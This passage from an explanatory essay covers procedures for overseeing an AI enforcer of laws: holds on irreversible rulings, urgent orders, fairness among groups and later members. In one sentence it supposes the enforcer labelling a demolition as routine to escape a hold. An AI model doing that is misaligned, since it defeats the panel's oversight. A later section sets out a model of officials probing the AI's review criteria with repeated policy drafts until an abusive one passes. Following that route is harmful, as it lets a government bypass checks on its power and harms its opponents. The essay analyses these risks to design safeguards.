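The panel can also decide a claim of new power once for all the cases that depend on it. Suppose 9,000 of the day's 10,000 held rulings are irreversible, and the other 1,000 rest on just 20 new claims of power. If people contest 2% of the 9,000, the panel has 180 rulings and 20 claims to read, which is exactly its capacity. These numbers are convenient, however. At 5%, the panel would need about 30 full-time readers instead of 13, and half an hour is probably too little time for a claim of new power.

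The enforcer must not choose which rulings to hold, because it could avoid a hold by labeling a demolition as routine. The gatekeepers could use a simple list instead. Contractors would demolish a building only with the court's signature, and banks would collect a fine only under a power on the approved list.

An objection also needs some force. In the European Union, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law concerns something member states should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can still go ahead. Rost notes that objections from twelve parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, and that the Commission withdrew its proposal. But the Commission said it did so because governments didn't support the law, not because it accepted the objections. An objection to an AI enforcer's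 ruling would be more useful if it suspended the ruling until the panel decided.

#### What if a ruling is urgent?

Putting a correct ruling on hold can do serious harm. Suppose the enforcer orders a warehouse to destroy food that it believes is contaminated. If the enforcer is right, each day of waiting causes $10,000 of harm, so a 14-day hold costs $140,000. If it is wrong, destroying the food wastes $1 million. Even with a panel that catches every mistake, the hold is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 12%.

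A temporary order can make waiting much cheaper. If the enforcer can seal the warehouse immediately, and the seal prevents 90% of the harm, the hold costs $14,000. The hold is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 1.4%, ignoring what the seal costs an innocent owner.

Temporary orders can also do permanent damage. A restaurant that closes for two weeks may never reopen, and a person jailed for a week can't get that time back. These orders should expire within days unless the panel confirms them. The legislature could also limit the enforcer to 50 urgent orders a day and have the panel read every one, which would leave time for 150 other cases. Fifty might be far too few in a disaster, so a named official would need the power to raise the limit briefly.

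### What could a later government do with these procedures?

A hold protects the mandate from the enforcer, but a later government might want to misuse the enforcer. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) argues that the procedures that make AI reviewable could help such a government do so.

Before an agency can use AI to apply a vague law, it has to turn the law into stable criteria for passing a decision or flagging it for attention. Peterson calls the boundary between the two outcomes the alignment surface. A new government can draft a policy, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does. The final version may look lawful and still weaken the checks on the government's power.

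A government that wanted to use a regulator against its political opponents would have to persuade many human officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If the regulator were an AI enforcer, the government might only have to find a wording the AI would accept.

In Peterson's formal model, the number of attempts matters a great deal. If each version has a 1% chance of passing and staying in force long enough to do serious damage, a government that can try 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it can try only 10, the chance is about 10%.

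Standard criteria also make open abuse easier to detect, so they can either reduce or increase the total danger. With illustrative numbers, the model can give these results for a government determined to abuse its power:

| How standardized the review is | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Halfway | 15% | 22% | 34% |
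| Fully | 0% | 39% | 39% |

Workload may push even well-meaning governments toward the bottom row. In Peterson's model, an agency that sends more decisions through AI than its staff can review has to decide more of the uncertain ones by standard rules. The same pressure would apply to the hold. A government with 10,000 held rulings a day and a panel that can read 200 would have a strong incentive to redefine the other 9,800 as routine.

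Caputo's dossier would help a court understand how the system makes decisions, but it might also help a new government work out how to get what it wants from the system. Peterson's paper recommends limiting how many versions officials can test, separating the people who review policies from those who carry them out, and reversing abuses quickly. It does not conclude that agencies should keep fewer records.

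Peterson presents a model and some predictions, but no data to test them. The danger would be smaller if the AI system only gave advice, and it might disappear if clearer criteria left few ambiguous cases to exploit. The danger also depends on what the law allowed before, since a government that can fire uncooperative officials may not need to search for loopholes.

### Can the procedures be fair to everyone?

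Deck-stacking is a problem if the enforcer applies rules that groups with different values have agreed to share. Suppose farmers, residents and manufacturers along a river create an enforcer to protect it. If the enforcer's procedures favor the farmers, the other two groups have less reason to accept its rulings.

Mirroring seems fairer because every group that took part in the negotiations gets a place, but a group can gain influence by splitting. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (the strictest), the farmers want a pollution limit of 8, the residents want 6 and the manufacturers want 2. If the enforcer settles on the average, the limit is about 5.3. If the manufacturers split into three associations, each with its own place, the average falls to 4. Weighting the groups by population would prevent this, but the largest group might then get its way every time.

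Equal access doesn't guarantee equal influence either, as Balla's study of Medicare fees showed.

It would be better for the groups to negotiate the limit when they write or revise the rules, rather than during enforcement. The enforcer would then apply the same limit to everyone. Each group would need the same rights to see the evidence, get notice of a ruling and contest it. Poorer groups might need money or an advocate to use those rights.

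Some procedures, however, can't be neutral. A polluter gains from every day a closure order is on hold, and the burden of proof favors one side whenever the evidence is unclear. The groups should make these choices openly instead of leaving them to whoever adjusts the enforcer's settings. Caputo uses the term "value laundering" for hiding a political choice inside a system that looks purely technical.

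#### Who speaks for people who arrive later?

The mirroring that McCubbins and colleagues describe would leave out a town built on the river 20 years later. Autopilot wouldn't help the town either, because it responds only to groups that already have a place in the procedures.

If anyone bound by a ruling could contest it, newcomers could defend themselves, but they couldn't change a rule that was unfair to them. The founders could appoint an advocate for future members, though the advocate would have to guess what those members would want. Giving newcomers a vote on revisions would protect them better, but how much better depends on the voting rule.

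Suppose there are five founding groups, and five more join later. If only the founders can vote, the newcomers depend on their goodwill. If all ten can vote and a change needs eight votes, any three groups can block it, so procedures that favor the founders will probably survive. If a change needs only six votes, six groups can rewrite the procedures at the expense of the other four.

An expiry date would force the founders to bargain with the newcomers, because they would need the newcomers' support to keep the enforcer running. But if renewal needed eight votes, any three groups that preferred no enforcement could shut it down. To weaken that threat, the founders could let an enforcer that isn't renewed keep issuing routine orders but not irreversible ones.

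The groups could also agree that changes to the procedures take effect only after several years. The delay may make it harder to predict who will gain, which makes it easier to agree on something fair. The enforcer could help by estimating how each proposal would have changed past rulings, but it should have no vote. Its supplier should not be able to change the procedures through a software update.
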